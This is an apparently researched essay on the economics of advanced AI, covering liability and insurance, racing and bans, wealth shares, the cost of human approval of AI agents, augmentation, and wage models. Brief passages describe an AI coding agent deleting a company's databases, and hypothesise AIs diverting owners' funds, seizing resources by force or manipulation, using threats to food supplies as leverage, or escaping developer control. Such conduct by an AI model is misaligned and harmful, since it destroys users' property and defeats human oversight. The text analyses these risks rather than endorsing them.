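Under strict liability, a company has to pay for the harm its product causes even if nobody was careless. This wouldn't deter the owner who put in 10, because a company with 10 can pay only 10. A capital requirement would work better, because if the owner had to put in more than 100, an even chance of losing it would outweigh an even chance of gaining 100.

Deterring owners from risking rare disasters requires them to have far more capital at stake. Suppose a venture has a 99 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 20,000. It loses 101 on average, but a risk-neutral owner will go ahead unless they stand to lose more than 9,900, or 99 times the possible gain. Requiring that much capital would exclude almost everyone except the very rich, even from ventures that are worth the risk.

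Compulsory insurance could deter the same owner without tying up so much money. A fair premium for full cover would be 200, twice the possible gain, so the owner would drop the venture. This works only if the insurer estimates the danger correctly and is able to pay. Neither insurance nor liability can compensate victims after a disaster that destroys the courts and the insurers, but a premium or a capital requirement can still discourage the gamble beforehand.

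### Liability law in late 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective products, including software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The text published by the Council of the European Union rules out national caps on damages. It also states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

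The directive still leaves many losses with the victims. Only individuals can claim, and not for property used exclusively for work. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. This defence could matter a great deal for new kinds of AI failure, although countries may remove it for some products. If the liable company is insolvent, countries may compensate victims through a special scheme, but they don't have to.

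National governments have been slow to apply the directive. By June 2026 only Hungary had adopted the necessary law, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in late 2025, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on similar treatment for software and AI, and expects to report late that year, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

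Members of the US Congress have made several competing proposals on AI liability. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would expose AI developers to strict liability (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026). In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

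A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers criminally as well as civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Criminal penalties could deter the people behind a thinly funded company, because limited liability does not protect them from prison, but the penalties would have less effect if no person was really in charge.

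### What insurers will cover

The largest AI companies face potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to specialist insurers quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models, but only up to $50 million, which is half a percent of a $10 billion claim. The head of Testudo, another AI insurer, said the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

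Ordinary business policies are also becoming less dependable as cover for losses from AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, published optional clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes a much broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley, for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes such exclusions and plans to steer its clients away from insurers that impose them.

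Some insurers that cover cyberattacks have added AI to their policies, but often with low limits. A company with $5 million of cover might have only $500,000 for AI losses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The article also describes an AI coding agent that deleted the databases of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds in April. Because the agent used valid credentials, a policy written for break-ins might not cover the loss.

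Insurers can cover many separate accidents because few happen at once, but copies of one AI model can all fail together. An executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error. Some industry officials want the US government to cover the largest losses. This would protect victims, but unless the government charged for the coverage, taxpayers would take on the loss and developers would again have a reason to gamble.

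### Forbidding the strategy

A majority could ban a strategy that endangers everyone. Unlike damages, a ban doesn't depend on the wealth of the party that breaks it, and it can take effect before any harm occurs. But it has to bind every party that could use the strategy. In Gan's model, when one company slows down voluntarily, its rivals slow only part of the way, so most of the benefit of a common rule is lost.

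Enforcement also depends on seeing what others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes two firms that each want to stop only if the other does. When neither can reliably tell whether the other has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, with each waiting for the other to give up.

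Existing agreements and proposals stop well short of a general ban. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Trahan is reworking a bill in Congress that would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models.

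Anthropic's draft bill would let a federal judge halt a model at the government's request. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The strategy in the earlier example, with a 1 percent chance of ruining the world each year, might never meet that test, because nobody could show that the disaster was near.

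## Whether people can keep pace through AI or augmentation

People who cannot stop AI owners from acting faster or taking more risk could try to match them. The simplest way is to let equally good AI invest their money. They could also work alongside AI and make the final decisions themselves, or use drugs, implants or software to speed up their own minds. Hiring AI immediately closes most of a gap in speed, but a gap in patience is harder to close because people can still withdraw their money and spend it.

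### Copying a rival's strategy

If an AI owner finds a very profitable way to invest, people with equally capable AI working for them could use it to do the same. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) extends this idea from investing to influence in general. Under this assumption, resources give people about as much influence as they would give unaligned AI (AI with goals its developers never intended). People who start with 99 percent of the resources should therefore end up with about 99 percent of the influence.

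Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* proves a version of this for games in which players divide a fixed total and the rules treat every player alike. Suppose ten equally large funds play such a game, nine owned by people and one by an AI. If each of the nine copies the AI's strategy and makes any random choices independently, all ten funds have the same expected result, so the AI can expect only a tenth of the total, whatever its strategy.

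More generally, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the expected total, for any whole number k above 1. The coalition doesn't have to understand why the strategy works. But the guarantee rises in steps, so a coalition with slightly less than two thirds of the players can be sure of only half the total, and a commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games it cannot get more.

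People who copy a strategy protect their share of the profit, but they don't make the strategy more profitable. If the total profit is fixed at $1 million, ten funds using the same strategy can expect $100,000 each.

Real investing differs from these games. The coalition has to know its rival's strategy, which a successful investor would try to hide. Taylor also notes that the best action depends on a player's circumstances. The owner of a copper mine can't copy the owner of a chip factory by ordering the same machines, and instead has to copy how the rival chooses investments. In a market where the fastest investor takes the gain, even someone who copies a strategy perfectly earns nothing if they act too late. The theorem also assumes that the total never changes, so it leaves out reckless strategies that risk destroying part of it.

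In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai objected that if people's AIs respect their limited judgement, people cannot copy strategies too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that an owner can give the AI a broad instruction, such as to make money and keep it under the owner's control, and let the AI choose the strategy. This works only if the owner can trust the AI without following its reasoning.

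### Where copying fails

An AI that keeps to safety rules may have to turn down profitable deals. Researchers call the performance lost by making AI safe the alignment tax. If this tax lowers the growth of people's wealth by 1 percentage point a year, AIs that start with 1 percent of all wealth would need about 460 years to reach half. Doubling the tax would halve that time. An AI that secretly worked for itself could take its owner's whole fortune at once, and no investment strategy would protect the owner.

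Even at equal rates of return, people who spend part of what they earn will accumulate wealth more slowly than AI owners who reinvest everything.

Christiano argues that people who care less about the distant future give AI a one-time advantage, after which each side's share of wealth stays stable. Suppose people hold 99 units of wealth and AI owners hold 1. If people locked 30 units in a fund that reinvested everything and spent the other 69, they would still hold about 97 percent of the remaining wealth. Wei Dai answered that even a one-time loss could be very large. If people locked away only 1 unit, AI owners would end up with half. The fund also has to stay locked, even though each generation of heirs would have more to gain by opening it.

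People also have to spend money to stay alive. If each person needs $5,000 a year, eight billion people need $40 trillion, almost half of what the world produced in 2018. In an economy ten times as large, the same spending would take less than 5 percent of output, provided AI owners did not bid up the prices of food, land and energy.

Physical vulnerability may matter more than the cost of living. A computer can keep running after a failed harvest or an epidemic, so threatening the food supply would give an AI that owns capital far more leverage over people than it would give people over the AI. People cannot copy that strategy, however much capital they own.

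### Old assets in a new economy

Even well-managed savings may be in the wrong assets. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge compares people in an AI economy with the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within 100 to 200 years they had at most a minor role, often without any violence. Industrialists started with much less, but factories and railways earned far more than farmland.

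The landowners could have sold their land and bought railway shares, and people today could try to buy a broad range of investments. Millidge doubts that this would work, because most of the growth in such a period comes from new companies that investors cannot easily buy into. Some of those companies need little money from investors. An industrialist could borrow enough to build one mill and use its profits to build the next, and founders of internet companies kept large stakes because they needed little outside money.

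People who do manage to invest may capture only part of the gain. Suppose people own every site where AI systems could build a factory, and rent each one out for $100,000 a year. They don't know that one site will earn its tenant $110,000 a year before rent and another $500,000. The tenant of the better site keeps $400,000 a year and can soon buy land of its own. Feudal landlords rarely had this problem, because they knew roughly what a field would yield and could charge the farmer nearly all of the surplus.

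Millidge concludes that people cannot keep their share of a growing economy unless they capture 100 percent of the new value, because AI systems will reinvest whatever they keep. This is correct in the very long run, but its speed depends on the size of the leak. Suppose people start with all the wealth, everyone reinvests everything at the same rate of return, and a fixed fraction L of what human capital earns goes to AI owners. Once the economy has grown to G times its original size, people's share is

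G^(−L).

| Leak to AI owners | People's share when the economy is 10 times as large | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 95% | 93% |
| 10% | 79% | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 32% | 10% | 3% |

With a leak of 1 percent, the economy would have to grow by a factor of about 10^30 before people's share halved. With a leak of 50 percent, it would only have to grow fourfold. Millidge thinks that established owners today capture less than half of the value of growth, but gives no data for this. Even in the bottom row, people are 32 times richer when the economy is 1,000 times as large. This fits Millidge's expectation that people could live in abundance while their share shrinks towards zero.

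Most of what established owners lose today goes to other people, mainly founders and early employees. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover to stop when the founders are AI systems that somebody owns as capital. In the factory example, the $400,000 would then go to whoever owned the AI tenant. Millidge's argument about wealth shares therefore holds only if AI systems keep their own earnings, in law or in practice. If they don't, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes the more likely danger, a static society in which those who already hold capital become a permanent ruling caste.

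The argument about control is harder to answer. Managers know more about a company than its investors do, and someone with shares in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any of them. AI managers that thought faster and understood the new industries better would widen this gap in knowledge, and people could lose control of their wealth long before they lost legal ownership of it.

Jan Kulveit's *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026) criticises economists, including Trammell, for assuming that property rights will survive such a change. In practice, a property right is often a row in a database, and it depends on a state willing and able to enforce it. Kulveit also compares people dealing with much more capable AI to a five-year-old dealing with parents, who can usually change what the child wants. An owner whose AI adviser shaped their wishes might approve every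 proposal it made and still feel in charge.

Kulveit recommends Millidge's essay and uses it to argue that people could end up with almost no capital even if no AI disobeyed anyone. Suppose a philanthropist creates a foundation to advance science, puts AI systems in charge because people would be less reliable guardians, and lets it keep and reinvest the income from its discoveries. The foundation does what its founder asked, but no person receives its income or can redirect it. A few such foundations that spent only on their mission could become wealthier than any human family.

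Kulveit goes too far in suggesting that an analysis with ten unexamined assumptions, each 60 percent likely, holds in only 0.6 percent of cases. That figure is correct only if the assumptions are independent, but several of Kulveit's examples, such as secure property and people's control of government, would probably hold or fail together.

### Index funds, good advice and votes

Optimists reply that good AI advice will be available to everyone. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out the argument that if everyone had almost equally good AI advisers, they would all earn the same return, and the distribution of wealth would stay roughly fixed. AI owners could then grow their wealth faster than people only by saving more or taking more risk.

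Many people have nothing for such an adviser to invest. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and it is usually an ordinary house that would contribute nothing to an automated economy.

Index funds also miss companies whose shares the public cannot buy. Private firms held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. If their value grew 10 percentage points a year faster than that of public companies, they would make up about three quarters of corporate wealth after 25 years. The share of the total owned by an investor who had held only public shares would fall to about a third of its original level. When private companies go public, index funds can buy them, but at prices that already include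 the growth.

Some of that growth reaches small investors, because public companies own stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI. Trammell and Patel attribute much of the shift towards private firms to technology that outsiders find hard to value. AI could reverse that shift by making such firms easier to value, or by pooling small savings cheaply enough to invest in them.

A majority also has powers that no investor has. Taylor's other theorem uses a game in which each player picks a number, and only those who pick the most popular number share the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number will take nearly everything. Elections are somewhat similar, since voters who agree can tax AI owners or refuse to recognise their property. Millidge expects humans' political power to outlast their economic power, and proposes using it to prevent AI populations that can copy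 themselves, trade and cover their own costs.

Kulveit's point about property also applies to AI owners, whose fortunes would depend on the same courts and databases as everyone else's. A government that people controlled could confiscate those fortunes. For this protection to work, voters would have to agree to it while AI systems influence what they want, and officials would still have to be able to enforce a decision that AI systems oppose. The protection is probably strongest early on, when AI owners have little wealth and governments depend on them least.

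### What approval costs

An owner can insist on approving an AI agent's decisions. An agent that makes one decision a minute makes 1,440 a day, but only about 24 if it has to wait an hour for approval before each one.

The owner can reduce the delay by requiring consent for only some of the agent's moves. If the agent needs consent for a fraction q of its moves and does nothing while it waits, it makes 1,440 ÷ (1 + 60q) moves a day.

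| Moves that need approval | Moves a day |
|---|---|
| All | 24 |
| 1 in 10 | 206 |
| 1 in 100 | 900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,358 |

If each move added a ten-thousandth of a percent to a fortune, the fortune would grow by about 53 percent a year on the logarithmic scale under the unsupervised agent, and by 0.9 percent under the agent that needed consent for everything. But few investors have an endless supply of such small gains, and an hour's wait makes no noticeable difference to a power station that takes five years to build. The owner could therefore approve large, slow investments with almost no loss of growth and set spending limits for the rest.

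The agent could also work on other projects while it waits, which would recover much of the lost output. The owner's attention would then be the limit. Someone who takes five minutes to check a proposal can check 96 in an eight-hour day. If one move in 100 needs approval, an agent that makes 900 moves a day sends nine proposals, so one person can supervise about ten agents. An owner with a thousand agents would need about a hundred people, or a second AI system, to check their proposals.

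Human approval is also worth less when people tend to follow the AI's suggestions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier (2026)* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell from roughly 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. Experienced radiologists were also misled, but less so. Better AI may make people less careful. Recruiters with a high-quality AI assistant assessed CVs less thoroughly, and performed worse, than recruiters who knew theirs was flawed.

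### What human judgement adds

Whether a person improves an AI's decisions depends largely on which of them is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer.

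People working with AI outperformed people working alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone.

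Two of the tasks, which had the same screen layout and equally accurate AIs, show this clearly. The table shows what the accuracy might be worth to an investor if each judgement were an even-money bet with the stake that the Kelly rule recommends.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews: correct | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Growth per bet | 0.5% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
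| Bird pictures: correct | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Growth per bet | 20.7% | 11.0% | 36.8% |

With human review, an investor loses a third of the growth that the AI would have achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, used AI agents to search for experiments that used generative AI, and found a similar pattern in 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which puts the average team ahead of about 70 percent of people working alone. In the 171 results that also tested the AI by itself, teams scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

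Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain it. They also included only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so the leading models of late 2026 are probably stronger relative to people than the AI in most of these experiments was. If so, a human veto on each decision would reduce performance more now than it did then.

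None of these averages measures how often a person prevents a disaster. An owner might sensibly accept slightly worse investments for a chance to catch the AI diverting money. For that purpose, the person should look for signs of theft or excessive risk instead of second-guessing every forecast.

Chess has a longer record of people working with machines. In "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, players could consult any software during a game. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later chess program to grade these teams' performances and a similar number by computers playing alone. The teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the later program's choice of move, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'.

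People could still contribute for years after that, at least when they had days to think about each move. In correspondence chess, where players may use software, Jon Edwards won a game in 2017 with a prepared twelfth move whose strength both people and machines had missed. But in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards writes that newer programs based on neural networks have made winning extremely difficult. He became the 32nd world champion with only two wins, one of them from an opponent's clerical error.

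In the next world final, which ended in August 2025, the players drew 126 of the 136 games. The other ten were wins against a former champion who died during the event (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Ten players shared the title.

In correspondence chess, players with equally good software all held their own. This suggests that people with good AI may be able to keep their share, but are unlikely to beat rivals by adding human insight. Markets are less forgiving than correspondence chess because competitors don't all start with equal resources or have several days to respond.

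### Speeding people up

Even a person who never sleeps and answers at once can absorb a proposal only at a limited speed. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a survey of human abilities by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates that people's useful output in tasks such as typing, reading and solving a Rubik's cube is about 10 bits a second. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so 10 bits a second is equivalent to picking one item out of about a thousand every second. The senses take in far more. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* repeats Zheng and Meister's estimate that the light-sensitive cells of one eye produce more than a billion bits a second.

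Speech appears somewhat faster than typing. People produce about six syllables a second, and languages with faster syllables pack less information into each, so according to *Professional or Amateur?*, speech carries about 35 to 40 bits a second. Part of the difference probably comes from how researchers count information, because a listener following the conversation can predict many of the syllables. Either way, a language model that writes 400 characters a second is 40 times as fast as an excellent typist who writes ten.

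The ways of augmenting people would close different gaps between them and AI owners.

| Method | Thinking speed | Number of minds | Risk attitude and patience | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulant drugs | Slightly, at best | No | No reliable change | Now |
| Choosing or editing genes | Modestly, at best | No | Unknown | Two decades after birth |
| Brain implants | Mainly faster communication | No | No | Early medical use |
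| Emulation in software | Yes | Yes | Only if someone alters the mind | Unknown |

Drugs such as caffeine and modafinil can keep a tired person alert, which helps an owner who has to answer an AI agent at night, but they do not multiply the speed of thought. Genetic changes come too late if growth is fast. At a growth gap of 20 percentage points, AI owners who start with 1 percent of wealth hold half after 23 years, when a child conceived at the start would be about old enough for a first job.

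Brain implants have so far mainly helped people who cannot move or speak. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported that an implant let a woman with motor neurone disease communicate at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds? (2026)* questions whether wider connections to the brain would speed up thought itself. Extra electrodes can record more of what the brain is doing, but recording the same thought in more detail does not produce a new one. The speed at which people form useful new thoughts may rise much more slowly than the number of electrodes.

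In the approval example, an implant would save little time. Suppose the owner needs an hour to answer each request and spends five minutes of it typing the reply. An implant that eliminated the typing would raise the agent's output from 24 moves a day to 26. The owner would have to answer every request within a minute, 60 times as fast as before, for the agent to make half of its possible 1,440 moves a day.

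An emulated person could keep pace with an AI agent. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson considers typical for emulated people, an hour's thought takes 3.6 seconds, so the agent could make 1,358 moves a day with full approval. Emulated people could also copy themselves. Zheng and Meister put the upper limit on what a brain's connections can store at roughly 60 terabytes (about 10^14 connections at 5 bits each), which fits on a few hard drives. An emulation might need much more detail than that, but storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

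Scanning a brain and making the copy work are much harder. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map does not show how each cell behaves. AI might speed up this research, but then AI fast enough to outgrow ordinary investors would exist before the first emulated person.

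If someone with $1 million made a thousand copies of their mind, the copies would have to split the money, leaving $1,000 each. They would increase their total wealth only if they could earn more than their hardware costs. They would have to compete for work with AI systems that don't need to reproduce a whole human brain. They might also lose the legal right to own anything, since Tennessee's definition of a person now excludes software and machines.

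Running faster could make an emulated person less patient in calendar time. Someone who discounts the future by 1 percent for each year they experience would, at ten times human speed, discount it by 10 percent for each calendar year. In the survival index, that adds nine points of impatience, enough to lose to an otherwise identical but slower rival. If hardware costs rise with speed, the faster person would also spend more. An emulated investor who wanted to keep a share of wealth might do better running slowly most of the time and speeding up only for decisions that could not wait.

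## What happens to people's share and income over time

Most of the earlier calculations took wages, rents and returns as given while one party's wealth outgrew another's. In a whole economy, these change as the faster-growing party gets richer. AI owners who save heavily can bid up the price of land, raise or lower wages, and drive down the return on everyone's savings. People's share and income therefore depend on what AI owners buy and build, as well as on how fast their wealth grows.

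### Humans and machines in one economy

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, treats people and machines as the same kind of entity. Each uses resources to maintain itself, supplies work, and multiplies if it gets more than it needs for upkeep. Economists usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in.

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, gives the equations for a simple case. With H humans and M machines, output is

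T^α × (H + aM)^(1−α).

Here T is the amount of land, energy and anything else in fixed supply ("land" for short), a is how much work a machine does relative to a person, and α is the share of output that goes to landowners. Each population stops growing when its members earn only enough to cover their upkeep.

Suppose landowners get half of output, people and machines need the same upkeep, and a machine does the work of four people. In the table, 1 stands for the number of people the land would support without machines.

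| Who owns the land | Humans | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (no machines exist) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Humans | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Half each | 0.93 | 2.18 | 3.1 |
| Machines | 0 | 4.00 | 4.0 |

Korinek calls the full range of possible populations the absorption frontier. If people own all the land, sufficiently productive machines let it support a third more people. A person's wage then covers only a quarter of their upkeep, and rent covers the rest. The machines earn exactly their upkeep, so one could describe them either as human property or as free but without wealth. In this example, machines that did less than twice a person's work would compete with people for land and reduce the number of people it could support.

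In the last row, machines that produce only for other machines can keep the economy running at four times its original size. This contradicts the common argument that an economy needs human customers.

Machines can move along the frontier in two ways. They can start with some assets and accumulate more within the system of property rights, because they are more productive or more patient. Kelly-like investing would give them a further advantage. They can also take resources outside that system by manipulation or force, as computer viruses already take computing power. To stay as numerous as they were before machines existed, people in the example would have to keep at least 56 percent of the land.

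Speed matters because AIs may multiply faster than people. In the model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), many AI generations pass for each human one, so modest growth per AI generation compounds quickly. Human numbers can still grow without limit in that model if the AI types that spread fastest are far enough from being purely self-directed.

Korinek's bleakest result concerns machines that keep getting more productive. Human wages and human numbers then shrink towards zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

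- Machines own nothing, so people receive all the rent.
- Machines have no use for the land and energy that go into goods for people.
- Machines cannot do without some good that only human labour can help produce.

In the simple example, people can more easily avoid being made worse off. If they keep half the land while machines become ten times as productive, rents rise enough for the land to support about eight times as many people as before. The danger is that people will sell or lose the land, which better machines alone do not cause.

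The model also assumes that people multiply until they have only enough to live on. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the pre-industrial world this way, with land as the most valuable input and most people at subsistence. In rich countries, though, people have had fewer children as their incomes rose, so extra rent would probably make them richer instead of more numerous.

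### When more capital helps workers

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel argue that this did not hold in the past but probably will in the future.

Suppose companies cannot easily replace workers with machines, and an economy produces 60 units, of which owners of capital get 20 and workers get 40. If the owners save enough to double their capital, output rises only to 72, because there are too few workers to make full use of the new machines. Companies compete for those workers, which raises total wages from 40 to about 58 and cuts the owners' income from 20 to about 14. (These figures assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, meaning that companies change their ratio of capital to labour by 0.5 percent for each 1 percent change in relative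 cost.)

Now suppose a machine can replace a worker completely. Output is again 60, but this time owners get 40 and workers 20. Doubling the capital raises output to 100 and the owners' income to 80, while wages stay at 20. Nothing corrects the inequality any more, and the owners can reinvest and double their capital again.

Trammell and Patel have good evidence that capital did not easily replace labour in the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which reached this conclusion for the US. They define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines can produce every good, or a close substitute for it. People might still work in that state, and even be paid well.

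After full automation, differences in saving and returns would compound, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back from wages. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the US, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return after full automation, the income Gini would settle at a high level, perhaps 0.95, compared with the highest national figure on record, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. If the rich saved more or earned higher returns, inequality would keep rising.

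Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is importing machines to make their workers more productive. Each country's income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with.

### Would labour's share really fall to zero?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income from 30 percent to 70 percent, but thinks that reaching 100 percent would take extreme conditions. One way to reach it is for capital to accumulate forever, which requires the yearly return on one more machine to always exceed the return savers demand for waiting plus the machine's yearly loss in value. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent, each new machine has to earn more than 33 percent a year, however many machines already exist. A shortage of land would be enough to stop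 this accumulation.

Albrecht's other route is for machines to become perfect substitutes for workers, but this does not make labour worthless at once. In the example above, machines can fully replace workers, yet wages stay at 20. Labour's share goes to zero only if capital keeps growing.

The point about obsolescence is stronger, but the progress that makes last year's chip obsolete also lets each newly invested dollar buy more computing. Trammell made a related point in a June 2026 interview with Patel and the economist Alex Imas. One robot might build a hundred in a year, but if the price of robots fell as fast as their number rose, their owner could buy no more consumer goods and services than before. Growth in the number of machines can therefore greatly overstate growth in wealth.

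Customers might also insist on human workers. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, by Ben Thompson, argues that people will always want art, company and entertainment from other people. It adds that farming's share of working Americans fell from 81 percent in 1810 to about 1 percent now, and that new, better-paid work replaced those jobs. Imas offers some experimental support for the first argument. People bidding real money for an art print valued it much more if they believed a person had made it, but much of that premium disappeared when they learned there were 500 copies.

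Trammell replied with the example of a medieval Mongolian economist, who might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, yurts and yoghurt and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and spending on singers remained negligible. Trammell expects the same with AI but concedes that either outcome is possible.

Even a strong preference for human company protects wages only while the people who have it hold much of the wealth. An AI that owns capital, or a person who wants only to build more data centres, has no obvious reason to pay for a human singer. Trammell and Patel conclude in the interview that whoever always wants more capital, whether a person or an AI, will save the most and eventually determine what the economy produces.

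### Does a smaller share matter, and who would own the capital?

Thompson asks why anyone should mind who owns the robots if robots can supply every material want. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, largely agrees, and would happily live in a world where other people own galaxies if he had a thousand times more wealth and did not age. Patel answers that such a gap would be hard to justify even if everyone had $10 million a year. A better objection, which Mowshowitz also accepts, is that great wealth buys political power, so someone with $10 million a year keeps it only as long as richer people choose not to take it.

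Mowshowitz and Thompson doubt the assumption that people would still own everything. Thompson finds it odd that AI would become so capable and yet obey the property laws of 2025. Mowshowitz argues that if AI systems are allowed to own capital, those instructed to maximise returns will end up with all of it, even if nobody violates humans' property rights.

The original essay hardly discussed AIs owning wealth, but its argument about saving applies equally to them. By June, Patel was using the same logic to predict that competition would favour the fastest-growing AI systems or AI-run companies. Current law doesn't let AIs own property, but an AI that controls a fortune in someone else's name could have much the same effect.

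### When wages rise and when they collapse

Trammell and Patel compare the world before and after full automation. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the years in between. It divides all work into small tasks of differing complexity. Machines can do tasks up to a level of complexity that rises each year, and people have to do the rest.

Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of the tasks that still need people, but it also lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks. In one example, with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent to what a machine of equal ability earns.

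New capital pushes wages back up by making labour scarce again, so wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to saving. The table gives long-run growth rates, calculated from the formulas and standard values in Korinek and Suh, for a world where some tasks always remain for people.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Growth of wages | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
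| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% | 18% |
| 20% | 0% | 18% |

Faster automation is good for workers up to a rate of 9 percent a year. At 12 percent, their pay still grows quickly, but their share of output shrinks towards zero. At 20 percent, capital cannot grow fast enough to match automation, and wages stop growing.

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse if machines eventually do everything, however much people save. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves some hard tasks unautomated. Wages collapse at first but start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make workers scarce again.

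Fixed resources such as land make the outlook worse. If they receive just 10 percent of output, wages peak after about ten years and then fall, even in the gentle 1 percent scenario. Automated research could have the opposite effect by making all inputs, including labour, more productive. Korinek and Suh expect both effects but do not combine them in one model.

Workers' share of income can also fall while their pay rises in a more ordinary investment boom. In *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026), AI does the work of extra employees and its owners collect the pay. If AI supplies nine times as much labour as people do, the workers' share falls to a tenth of its former level. Their wages still end up higher than before the boom, because companies also add ordinary equipment. The AI's owners save much of their new income, which lowers the interest rate. With a lower return,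 heavy savers pull ahead of everyone else more slowly, so part of the old self-correction would survive.

### Labour's share in 2026

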